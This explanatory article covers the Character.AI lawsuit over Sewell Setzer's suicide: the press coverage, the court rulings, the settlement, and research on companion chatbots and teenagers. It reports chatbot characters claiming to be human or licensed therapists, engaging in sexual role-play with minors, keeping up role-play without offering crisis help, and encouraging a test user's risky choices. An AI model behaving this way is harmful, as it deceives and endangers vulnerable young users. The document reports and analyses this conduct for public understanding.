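# The New York Times coverage of Character.AI and the Sewell Setzer lawsuit

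## What The New York Times reported

On 23 October 2024 The New York Times published "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?" by its technology columnist Kevin Roose. The article was about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who had died by suicide that February after months of conversation with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, was suing the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) credits the Times with the first report of the suit. The complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), has a filing date of 22 October, the day before the article was published.

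### The company and its characters

Character.AI offered companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or character in open-ended conversation. For *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old's suicide, mom's lawsuit alleges*, Greenfield (2024) interviewed Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents. He said companions are meant to form or simulate a relationship, unlike a bank's service bot, which is meant to complete a task. According to Common Sense's guide for parents, companions also remember personal details from earlier conversations, imitate empathy, and agree with the user more readily than ordinary chatbots.

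Every character on the app used the same kind of large language model, a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Here it received a description of the character and the conversation so far. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives the fullest account of how this worked. The order ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, so the judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true. Users made a character by entering a name, a description and a "definition", and could share it or keep it private. They could also write personas for themselves. These inputs influenced the replies, but the company's programming and training data had more influence. Three moving dots suggested that the character was typing. Replies included hesitations such as "Uhm", and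 many characters insisted that they were real people when users asked.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021, after leaving Google. De Freitas had led Google's work on LaMDA, a language model for free conversation, and they had wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, according to the court's summary of the allegations. Quartz also links Shazeer's departure to Google's refusal to release his chatbot. Character.AI opened on the web in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. The next spring, a $150 million investment round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz valued the company at about $1 billion. Discussing the intended users at a conference in 2023, Shazeer said there were "billions of lonely people out there" and that a friend was something one could "do really fast". Futurism quoted these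 remarks alongside the Times's reporting.

Both founders were back at Google by the time Roose's article appeared. In August 2024, in a deal worth about $2.7 billion, Google had agreed to license Character.AI's language model non-exclusively and hire Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their staff. The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that 30 researchers followed them, from a company of roughly 130 people, and that investors were paid $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round. Character.AI kept its chatbots but stopped training its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. According to Quartz, Google insiders told The Wall Street Journal that getting Shazeer back was the largest factor in the price. Garcia's lawyers cited this history in calling Google a "co-creator" of the app. Character.AI has since said that the licence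 was a one-time transaction and that it has no continuing relationship with Google.

### Sewell Setzer and "Dany"

Setzer began using the app in April 2023. He talked with several characters, but mostly with one he called Dany, which another user had modelled on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in "Game of Thrones", without HBO's permission. BGR's *Family sues after teen obsessed with Character.AI commits suicide* (2024), the most detailed account of Roose's article, says he messaged the character dozens of times a day and engaged in long role-play, some of it romantic or sexual. Much of the rest was ordinary conversation in which he confided in Dany. The Week's *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat* quotes the Times's description of the character in this role as a "judgment-free sounding board".

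His family and friends noticed only that he was withdrawing. He stopped enjoying Formula 1 and no longer played Fortnite with his friends, Futurism reports, citing the Times. His grades dropped and he got into trouble at school. He also left the junior varsity basketball team, his mother says in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, and the family found him a tutor and a therapist. The therapist saw him five times and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a childhood condition of severe and persistent irritability. He had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a small child but had not had serious behavioural or mental health problems before this. According to Garcia's pleadings, the therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

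BGR and Futurism both repeat the article's report that Setzer knew Dany was a program. He was attached to her anyway. He sometimes told the character that he was thinking about suicide. In the exchange the Times printed, the chatbot, writing as Dany, told him not to talk that way and said she would not let him hurt himself. He died on 28 February 2024. In his last messages, which were to the character, he wrote about coming home to her, and the chatbot told him to come.

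The account that Setzer's decline followed his heavy use of Character.AI rests on his family's memories and Garcia's allegations. That order is consistent with the conversations having made him ill, but also with him having turned to the chatbot because he was already struggling. The conversations and his troubles may also have made each other worse.

### What the company and Google told the paper

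Roose had seen a draft of the complaint and interviewed Garcia, who is a lawyer. According to BGR's summary, she accused the company of recklessly offering teenagers lifelike companions without proper safeguards, collecting their data, building in addictive features and steering them towards sexual conversation. "I feel like it's a big experiment," she told the paper, "and my kid was just collateral damage." One of her lawyers, Matthew Bergman, had previously worked on asbestos cases, and he compared releasing the app to releasing asbestos fibres in the street.

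Character.AI, which then claimed more than 20 million users, told the Times that Generation Z and younger millennials made up a significant part of them, but declined to say how many were minors. BGR concluded from the article that the app had lacked guardrails for conversations about suicide. Slashdot's *Teen Dies After Intense Bond with Character.AI Chatbot* (2024) reports that Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said it took user safety very seriously. The company promised a notice after an hour's use and a firmer reminder that characters are fictional. It had already added a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line. The Week dates the company's changes to the preceding six months, and so after Setzer's death. Nover, in *Is AI responsible for a teen's suicide?*, was unimpressed by the pop-up because search engines and social media platforms had offered the same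 thing for years.

A Google spokesperson told the Times that Google had access to Character.AI's underlying models but not to its products or data. This describes the arrangement after the licensing deal, but it doesn't address the allegation that Google had contributed money, staff and technology while the app was being designed. Garcia needed that allegation to keep Google in the case.

### Hard Fork and the spread of the story

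Two days after the article, Roose discussed the case on Hard Fork, the technology podcast he co-hosts for the Times, in the episode *The Elon-ction + Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024). The guest was Laurie Segall, a journalist who runs Mostly Human Media, and the conversation turned to what AI companies could do to make their apps safer for children. The programme notes give the number of the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, 988, and list the article under a second headline, which replaces "A.I." with "a Chatbot Named Daenerys Targaryen".

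Roose also played part of his interview with Garcia. In Greenfield's account of the clip, Garcia noticed her son absorbed in his phone and asked whom he was talking to. He told her it was just an AI bot, not a person. She felt relieved and took it for one of his little games. She discovered the extent of the conversations only after he died. In the same article, Torney advises parents to ask more when a child mentions talking to a chatbot, and not to assume the conversation is safer because no person is involved.

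Segall had been following the case for months and had recorded her own interview with Garcia. She discussed it the day before Hard Fork came out, in the Center for Humane Technology's *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024). The Times published first, but at least one other newsroom also had access to the family.

BGR, Futurism and Slashdot all ran the story within a day or so, relying on the Times's reporting. Futurism added an earlier finding that users could easily get around the app's ban on sexual conversation. Others used the court papers. Miller and Lennett analyzed the complaint claim by claim and asked a law professor about its chances, while WUSF (2024), a Florida public radio station, based its story on the complaint alone. The Week combined reporting from the Times, the Associated Press, The Washington Post and The Verge, and Greenfield used the case to write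 a guide to warning signs for parents.

Later accounts described the chatbot's role in more definite terms than the Times had. The Times headline was a question, and its subheading, which appears in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024), a notice from the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing Garcia, attributed the claim that the boy was obsessed to his mother. Greenfield's headline said that a chatbot "prompted" the death, citing the lawsuit. The headline of a later opinion piece by Turkle and Pataranutaporn, *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, presented as fact a motive that nobody can now confirm. In September 2025, Torney (2025) cited Roose's article in written testimony to the US Senate, first in a list of sources for the statement that real harm was "already documented". The article documented a death and an attachment, but its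 headline left open whether the attachment led to the death.

### Objections to the framing

The earliest considered response came within days, in Max Read's newsletter post *do we really need chatbots*. Read doubted that the "A.I." in the story mattered as much as it seemed to. Setzer had a mood disorder and might have withdrawn anyway, and Read questioned whether he would have been much healthier after spending the same hours on X, Discord or YouTube. He stressed that the bot had not talked Setzer into suicide and had at least once tried to talk him out of it. But Read was unsure of his own suggestion, because some people do seem especially prone to obsession with chatbots. He cited users of Replika, another companion app, who said that a change in their bot's personality had left them depressed. His conclusion was more radical than Garcia's. He argued that conversation is only one way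 of presenting a language model, chosen because it is familiar and sells well, and he was drawn to a proposal to forbid such programs to say "I".

Garcia (2025) in effect answered Read's first doubt before the Senate, although she was not addressing him. She alleged that the companies had designed their chatbots to hook children, with human mannerisms, constant validation of the child's feelings, and a memory detailed enough to amount to a psychiatric profile. A video feed can absorb a teenager for hours, but it does not write back to him as if it loved him. If her description is right, these chatbots differ in kind from other apps, at least for a lonely user.

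A second criticism was about how legislators used the story. Discourse Magazine's *Don't Let Edge Cases Define AI Rules* (2025) begins with Roose's article and then describes how a California senator cited Setzer's death when he introduced a bill requiring warnings that chatbots are not human, and how lawmakers or their staff invoked it over bills in New York and Connecticut. The magazine argues that none of this would have saved him, because the app already displayed a notice above every chat that everything characters say is made up, and because Roose reported that Setzer knew this. This is a strong argument against labels, but it gives weaker support to the magazine's larger conclusion that the case gives no ground for regulation, since a user who becomes attached to a program while knowing what it is should worry a designer more than one who is simply mistaken.

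Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* examines the transcripts and argues that the public narrative, in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, goes further than the evidence. One line that many reports quoted as encouragement came from a reply that otherwise pleaded with him not to consider it. The talk of coming home, which a human reader might take as a euphemism, could have been a literal invitation back to a fictional kingdom within the role-play. This reading of the words is persuasive, and BGR had reached much the same view on the day the Times published. But the lawsuit did not depend on encouragement alone. Nover reports Garcia's allegation that the chatbot never broke character or offered a crisis line. That charge remains serious even if every line of Dany's was a plea to stay alive, because a plea within the role-play alerted nobody outside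 it. Freethink concedes this and allows that a lawyer might make a case for negligence from it. It also notes that many users act out crises they are not having, and that a system that raised the alarm each time would waste the time of emergency services.

### The paper's later coverage

In August 2025 Times reporter Kashmir Hill wrote about another suicidal teenager, who had confided in ChatGPT, and that October The New York Times Magazine published an article by Jesse Barron on the Setzer case. At the end of that month Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. *Character.AI's Teen Chatbot Crackdown + Elon Musk Groks Wikipedia* (2025), an episode of Roose's podcast Hard Fork, treated this as a major development for child safety and discussed how other companies might respond. In January 2026 the Times reported that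 Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), which draws on that report, lists her suit as one of five, from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, that the companies agreed to settle together.

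## Whether the chatbot is a defective product or protected speech

Before Garcia settled, a federal judge had to decide whether her claims could go forward. Much depended on how the law classifies a chatbot's replies. The First Amendment's protection of free speech shields the company from most liability for their effects if they are like the words of a novel, but product liability law makes the company liable for harm caused by a defect or a missing warning if the app is like a car.

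### Garcia's case

Garcia filed a 93-page complaint, *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024), and later amended it twice. Her main claim was strict liability, which requires an injured person to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. She alleged that the product was defective because its characters resembled people. The company advertised "AIs that feel alive", and the characters' hesitations, typing dots and claims to be human encouraged a child to treat the program's output as if a person had said it and meant it.

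Garcia pointed to Google to show that Character.AI could have foreseen the danger. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models, had warned that people read intentions into fluent text because that is how they understand one another. Timnit Gebru, a co-author, had co-led Google's AI ethics team until Google fired her in a dispute over the paper. In a sworn declaration for the plaintiffs, Gebru quotes the paper's warning that applications built to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms". Garcia attached the declaration to her Senate testimony, along with other court filings.

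Under Garcia's theory, a character that wrote only kind things could still be defective if its kindness drew a lonely 14-year-old away from everyone else. The theory does not depend on any single bad reply, so Freethink's reading of the last messages as innocent does little to weaken it.

Her other claims were more conventional. She alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers but did not adequately warn parents, while app stores listed the app as suitable for ages 12 and up until the summer of 2024. She also alleged that characters engaged in sexual role-play with a boy the company knew was a minor, violating a Florida statute on the online exploitation of children. Some characters presented themselves as licensed therapists, which she called a deceptive trade practice.

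Garcia also argued that the company could have made the app safer at negligible extra cost by checking ages, letting users report bad conversations and exclude indecent content, and leaving out the human mannerisms. Her case was strong on age checks and reporting buttons, which were already common in other software. But a character without human mannerisms would be a rather different product, and many adults presumably used the app for those mannerisms.

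In her claims against Google, Garcia alleged that the founders left the company to develop a risky product without Google's name on it, and that Google helped them build it and later took back the people and the technology. She pleaded much of this "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for what they believe but cannot yet prove.

### The defence

The defendants filed their motions to dismiss on 24 January 2025. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes Character Technologies, Character.AI's legal name, as arguing that Garcia's suit "would impose liability for expressive content" and violate the rights of millions of users. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, asks whether chatbots have some of the free speech rights of people. The company relied on its users' right to receive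 the words, whoever or whatever produced them, so its argument did not require chatbots to have rights. Most of those users came to no harm, and a ruling that made the app too risky to offer would take it away from all of them.

The company could also cite decades of precedent. According to Futurism, it argued that the First Amendment rules out liability even for "speech allegedly resulting in suicide". In *Watters v. TSR*, a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. A federal court in Kentucky held that the First Amendment protected the game, and the appeals court declined to extend strict liability to words and pictures. Courts took a similar view of a video game that a mother blamed for the stabbing of her son, and of the films, games and websites that bereaved families blamed for a fatal shooting. Courts have good reason to be reluctant, because if authors were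 liable for the reaction of their most vulnerable reader, they would have to write for that reader alone. But none of these precedents dealt with a work that replied to its user or adapted to what he had confided earlier.

The company added that the app was a service, not a product. It also denied owing Setzer any duty, since Florida law does not generally make people responsible for preventing the suicide of someone who is not in their custody.

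Google argued separately that it neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in the company and selling it computing services did not amount to aiding and abetting. Shazeer supported part of this in a sworn declaration of August 2025, also among the filings attached to Garcia's testimony. He stated that the company's model drew on research he had published while at Google but contained none of Google's trade secrets, code or data. He added that nearly all the computing power came from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023, and that Google won the cloud contract that May in competition with another supplier.

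If that is accurate, the app had been running for months before Google became its main supplier, and the claim that it could not have existed without Google looks weak. But Shazeer was a defendant, and Garcia's lawyers disputed his account of why he left. They quoted him as saying of the new company, "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can".

### Why Section 230 may not apply

American internet companies sued over harmful content usually invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information supplied by "another information content provider." Anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as its content provider. If a user posts a threat on a social network, the user is its content provider, so the network is immune.

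A character's reply is harder to attribute to someone other than the company. The user wrote the message that prompted it, and another user may have written the character's description, but the company's model composed the reply. Garcia's complaint anticipated this point, stating that the app does not work through the exchange of third-party content and is itself an information content provider. The company could have replied that a user had invented Dany, but that would have been a partial answer at best, because according to Garcia, the company's programming and training data shaped custom characters more than their creators did.

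To get around Section 230, Garcia had to treat the chatbot's replies as the company's own creation, and to get around the First Amendment, she had to deny that they were speech. The two claims are a little awkward together but compatible, because Section 230 depends on who produced the information, while the First Amendment depends on whether anyone expressed anything by it. An appeals court might still have questioned how the company could be liable as the author of the replies without having expressed anything by them. Section 230 played no part in the ruling that followed.

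### Judge Conway's order

Anne Conway, a senior federal judge in Orlando, heard argument on 28 April 2025 and signed her 49-page decision on 20 May. The decision, *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), let most of the case proceed, and Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called it the first ruling of its kind. Conway took Garcia's allegations as true and decided only whether they plausibly amounted to a legal claim.

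Conway first considered whether her court had power over the founders. Garcia conceded that they had no personal ties to Florida that would give it this power, but argued that the company was their "alter ego", a corporation they controlled so completely and used so improperly that its contacts with Florida counted as theirs. Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence for this and allowed the founders to renew their objection afterwards.

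Google stayed in the case on two theories. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product that becomes defective as a result. Conway held that published research would not count as a component, but Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and technology, and that its specialised chips were essential to the app.

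Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. To find knowledge, Conway relied on allegations that Google's staff had documented the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which Garcia said the app was built. To find substantial help, she contrasted Google's tailored cloud services with Twitter, which the Supreme Court had declined to hold liable for terrorists' use of a platform open to everyone. The finding about knowledge seems weaker. Google could know that its own model was risky without knowing that another company was selling a defective app. The link was the claim that the app and LaMDA shared technology, which Shazeer later denied under oath.

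Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But the company still had to show that the characters' output was speech, and she found its argument weak. It had likened the characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which involve protected speech. Conway replied that the question was *how* the characters resembled these things. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot. The defendants, she wrote, had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

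Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms moderate posts. Barrett wrote that an algorithm written to remove posts with a particular message carries out a human choice. But if the owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to classify which posts are hateful, perhaps no human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought the characters' output looked more like the second situation, so she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

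AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the result a mistake because the characters answer a user's words with words. A better objection to the reasoning is that Barrett was asking whether a platform's owner had expressed something, whereas the company had based its defence on listeners' interests. A reader may have a right to a text whether or not anyone meant it. Conway accepted that listeners have rights, then looked for a speaker's choice without explaining why those rights should depend on one.

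Supporters of the decision have overstated it in the other direction. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes the judge as concluding that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. She did not go that far, and she agreed with the defendants that the intent test Garcia proposed comes from cases about symbolic conduct, such as flag burning, although she added that speech in words must be expressive too.

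Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, but they disagree about software. Conway followed a Florida trial court that had allowed a product claim against the ride-hailing company Lyft over a crash allegedly caused when its app distracted a driver. That claim concerned the app's design, not any idea it conveyed. She held that Character.AI was likewise a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under this distinction, missing age checks and reporting tools count as design, while a character's remarks about suicide count as expression. Human mannerisms are harder to classify, because a written "Uhm" is both a design choice and a word, but Conway treated them as design.

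She then reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Read literally, this would erase her own distinction, because a model's design makes all of its output possible. At trial Garcia would have had to connect a particular defect more closely to the death. Inadequate age checks alone would not have established that connection. The app accepted 14-year-olds, so knowing Setzer's age would have helped only if the company had also turned teenagers away or given them something safer.

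Conway's rulings on the individual claims were as follows.

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | Survived | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the risks; she did not have to show a habit of heeding warnings |
| Negligence | Survived | The defendants had no custody of Setzer, but they created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
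| Negligence per se (breach of the child exploitation statute) | Survived | Neither side had properly argued whether the exchanges met the statute's definition |
| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Characters claimed to be real people, and some to be mental health professionals |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | Access to the app may not have been fair payment for Setzer's personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed for good | Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, and the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer, not at his mother |

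She also dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, as Garcia had requested.

The deceptive practices claim shows how much the assumption of truth can matter. Garcia alleged that her son was too immature to understand that Dany was not real, and Conway had to accept that allegation as true. The Times had reported that he knew Dany was a program, and he had told his mother much the same, so a jury would have heard both accounts.

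The order does not establish that the app was defective, that Google knew of a defect, or that the conversations caused the death, and it does not bind other judges. On causation, Garcia's lawyers told the court in September 2025 that their most significant evidence so far was a message Setzer had sent to the character minutes before he died. Its wording is blacked out in the public filing. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read her son's final words, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. Even if the message tied his death directly to the character, it would not show what he would have done had he never used the app.

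### The appeal request and the settlement

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss normally cannot appeal until the case is over. A federal statute makes an exception for a disputed legal question that could decide the case, if both the trial judge and the appeals court agree. In June 2025 Character Technologies asked Judge Conway to allow such an appeal. FIRE, a free speech organisation, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that early rulings on a new medium shape later ones and that uncertainty in the meantime discourages people from speaking. One reason to wait was that the appeals court would have had to rule on whether a model's output is protected speech without evidence about how the model produced that output or how much the company steered it.

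No appeals court decided the question before the parties settled. The lawsuit continued in Orlando, where Setzer's father joined as a plaintiff that July and the founders again argued that the court lacked jurisdiction over them. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his law blog, Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits but warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

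Other families also sued. In December 2024, two Texas parents, identified only by initials, filed the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) on behalf of their children against the same five defendants. Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in Colorado in September 2025, and another family sued in New York. Attorneys general later summarised the private suits as alleging that the chatbots manipulated and isolated children and exposed them to sexual and violent content. None of these cases produced a ruling comparable to Conway's.

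On 7 January 2026 the parties told Conway that they had reached a settlement in principle through mediation. The defendants also settled the four other suits, KEYT reported. The suits concerned the suicides of two teenagers and other injuries, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The parties did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Conway closed the case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

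The settlements took nine months to complete. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets published by the maker of an app called veisund, gives the fullest account. The families' agreements were part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California probate court approved in July 2026. A referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October, the day before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. On 15 October Garcia and Setzer's father gave notice of dismissal with prejudice, which bars them from bringing the same claims again, and the Texas case ended the same way six days later. Moen traces four such dismissals in all, though five suits were reported settled in January. He also reports that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

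## Whether companion chatbots harm vulnerable teenagers

The Times asked in its headline whether A.I. could be blamed for one suicide, but many of its readers were asking whether companion chatbots are dangerous for teenagers generally. Evidence on one question may be of little help in answering the other.

No record can show what Sewell Setzer would have done without the app. To judge whether the conversations contributed to his death, investigators can only compare his messages with his school record and his therapist's notes, date by date, and decide which explanation fits best. To learn whether companion chatbots raise the risk of suicide among teenagers in general, researchers would have to compare rates among users and otherwise similar non-users over time or, better, assign the app at random. An app could also be harmless in one version and harmful in another. Testing this requires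 a comparison in which only the design varies, for instance between a character that professes love and one that does not.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of American high school students said they had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% reported an attempt. If an app had a million users of that age with the same rates, about 204,000 of them would have considered attempting suicide and 95,000 would have attempted it. Many conversations about suicide would therefore take place on the app even if it had no effect on anyone.

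Deaths are much rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that five in every 100,000 of these teenagers die by suicide each year. Then 50 of the million would die even if the app had no effect, and some of their parents would find recent conversations with a character on the phone. If the app raised the risk by a fifth, 60 would die. A newspaper that reported five of the deaths could print the same five stories in either case. Even someone who knew that the app had caused ten of the 60 deaths and prevented none could say only that a death picked at random had a one in six chance of being among the ten. Details about the particular teenager could make that chance much higher or lower.

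A low death rate would not show that the app was harmless either. If only 45 of the million died, the app might have prevented five deaths and caused none, or prevented 15 and caused ten. A company could therefore truthfully report that its users died less often than other teenagers even if its app had contributed to one boy's death.

Character.AI would not tell the Times how many of its users were minors, and surveys of teenagers disagree about what counts as a companion. Common Sense Media's widely quoted estimate is that 72% of teenagers have used one. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this figure alongside an AI developer's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and suggest that such figures may rest on different definitions. Lonely or depressed teenagers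 may also be more likely to sign up, in which case users would have a higher suicide rate than their classmates even if the app were harmless.

### The case for concern

Turkle and Pataranutaporn object to the simulated affection itself. They write that a chatbot's emotion is "a performance of emotion" and that its makers encourage users to believe it cares about them. They think age limits and better handling of self-harm are worth discussing but distract from the larger point that artificial intimacy cannot replace human connection. On this view, a companion with flawless safety filters would still be a problem. But they do not show that the performance hurts anyone, and people also take comfort from novels whose characters cannot care about them. The danger is greater if a user relies on a chatbot instead of people who might notice that he is in trouble, and researchers can try to measure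 whether this happens.

Young teenagers respond to affectionate wording from chatbots. Kim, Xie and Yang (*I am here for you*, 2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot says that it cares and has "got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it gives similar advice but mentions that AI does not experience feelings. The adolescents felt closer to the affectionate version (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and found it more human-like (4.03 against 3.30) and somewhat more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64). Those who preferred the affectionate version had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plainer version or liked both.

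Because each adolescent rated both versions, the wording is a good explanation for the difference in ratings. But they were reading someone else's short conversation, so the experiment cannot show what months of such conversations would do to them. Lonely teenagers' preference for the affectionate version is also not evidence of harm, because they would presumably prefer it if it were good for them, too.

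A character is also available at any hour. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, worry that a suicidal teenager who feels understood by a chatbot will put off telling a parent or a professional. The researchers work for Crisis Text Line, which counsels people by text message, so they have a professional stake in where such teenagers turn. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the idea in young people. Their nearest evidence comes from interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing.

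The evidence on how companions respond to distress is more direct. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 popular chatbots, 15 of them companions and ten general assistants. One researcher held three conversations with each chatbot, posing as an adolescent with suicidal thoughts, a victim of sexual assault and a drug user. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

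| Rating of the response | Companions (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |
| Empathetic | 42.2% | 93.3% |

The last row is surprising because companion apps are marketed as warm. The gap is large, but it doesn't show that companion design is the cause. Companion apps may differ from assistants in their underlying models and in how much their makers spend on safety, as well as in their purpose.

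The closest look at Character.AI itself is Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), prepared with Nina Vasan and Darja Djordjevic of Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. Testers posed as users of various ages, including 14 and 17, and tried to elicit harmful responses such as sexual misconduct, manipulation, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. Characters generally gave a hotline number or another suitable reply when a tester made an intention to self-harm obvious, but not always when the prompt was less direct. After a tester talked of hearing voices and not eating, one character stopped expressing concern and wrote enthusiastically about a camping trip away from people. Another supported a supposed 14-year-old's decision to leave school. Characters often said they were not human, but on every test account some also claimed to be real or to have feelings.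 Some testers found almost no restrictions in voice mode, where a character engaged in sexual role-play with an account whose user had given her age as 14.

Common Sense Media rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and advised that nobody under 18 should use the app. Its testers were looking for failures and did not publish how many attempts each one took, so their results don't show how often an ordinary teenager would see such replies. They also tested a later version than the one Setzer used, after the company had added protections for teenagers. The assessment also presents as fact the allegation that a character encouraged Setzer to take his own life. Still, the recommendation does not depend on how often the failures occur, because a parent may reasonably keep a child off an app that produces such replies at all.

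### The case for benefit

Critics worry about some of the same features that users praise. Even Common Sense Media acknowledges that a character can be a safe place for teenagers to raise subjects when they have nobody to talk to or are not ready to talk to the people around them. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or a condition that required professional help. These children may benefit most from a patient listener, but may also be harmed most by a bad one.

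*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports an experiment in which people used a chatbot daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Common Sense Media objects that a week is too short and that loneliness fell similarly in the control group, which had no companion. The second objection goes too far, because the chatbot users were still less lonely than the control group on most days. But feeling better just after a conversation is a modest benefit, and the analysis included only participants who completed all seven days.

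A longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among the 183 participants over 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, and it could certainly miss a serious effect on a few people.

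Companion developers have often cited an older, more dramatic finding from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 students aged 18 or over who used Replika in late 2021. Thirty of them, or 3%, volunteered that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide, which the abstract describes more loosely as halting their suicidal thoughts. Of the remaining students, 23% said Replika stimulated their interactions with other people, 8% said it replaced those interactions, and 69% reported neither.

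Some of the thirty may well be right about what saved them, but they could not observe what would have happened without the app, any more than a bereaved parent can. The survey also included only people who had used Replika for more than a month, which left out anyone who had quit sooner because the app made things worse. It could not include anyone who had died. Without a group of similar students who did not use Replika, we cannot tell how many would have come through a crisis anyway and credited whatever they had relied on.

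Replika has also changed since then. In 2021 it combined generated text with scripts written by clinical psychologists, and certain keywords about suicide or abuse triggered an immediate referral to a crisis line. If Replika did save lives, that is evidence for a companion with those features.

### Heavy use over weeks and months

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Pataranutaporn was a co-author, and four other co-authors worked at OpenAI, whose chatbot they were testing. The team asked 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

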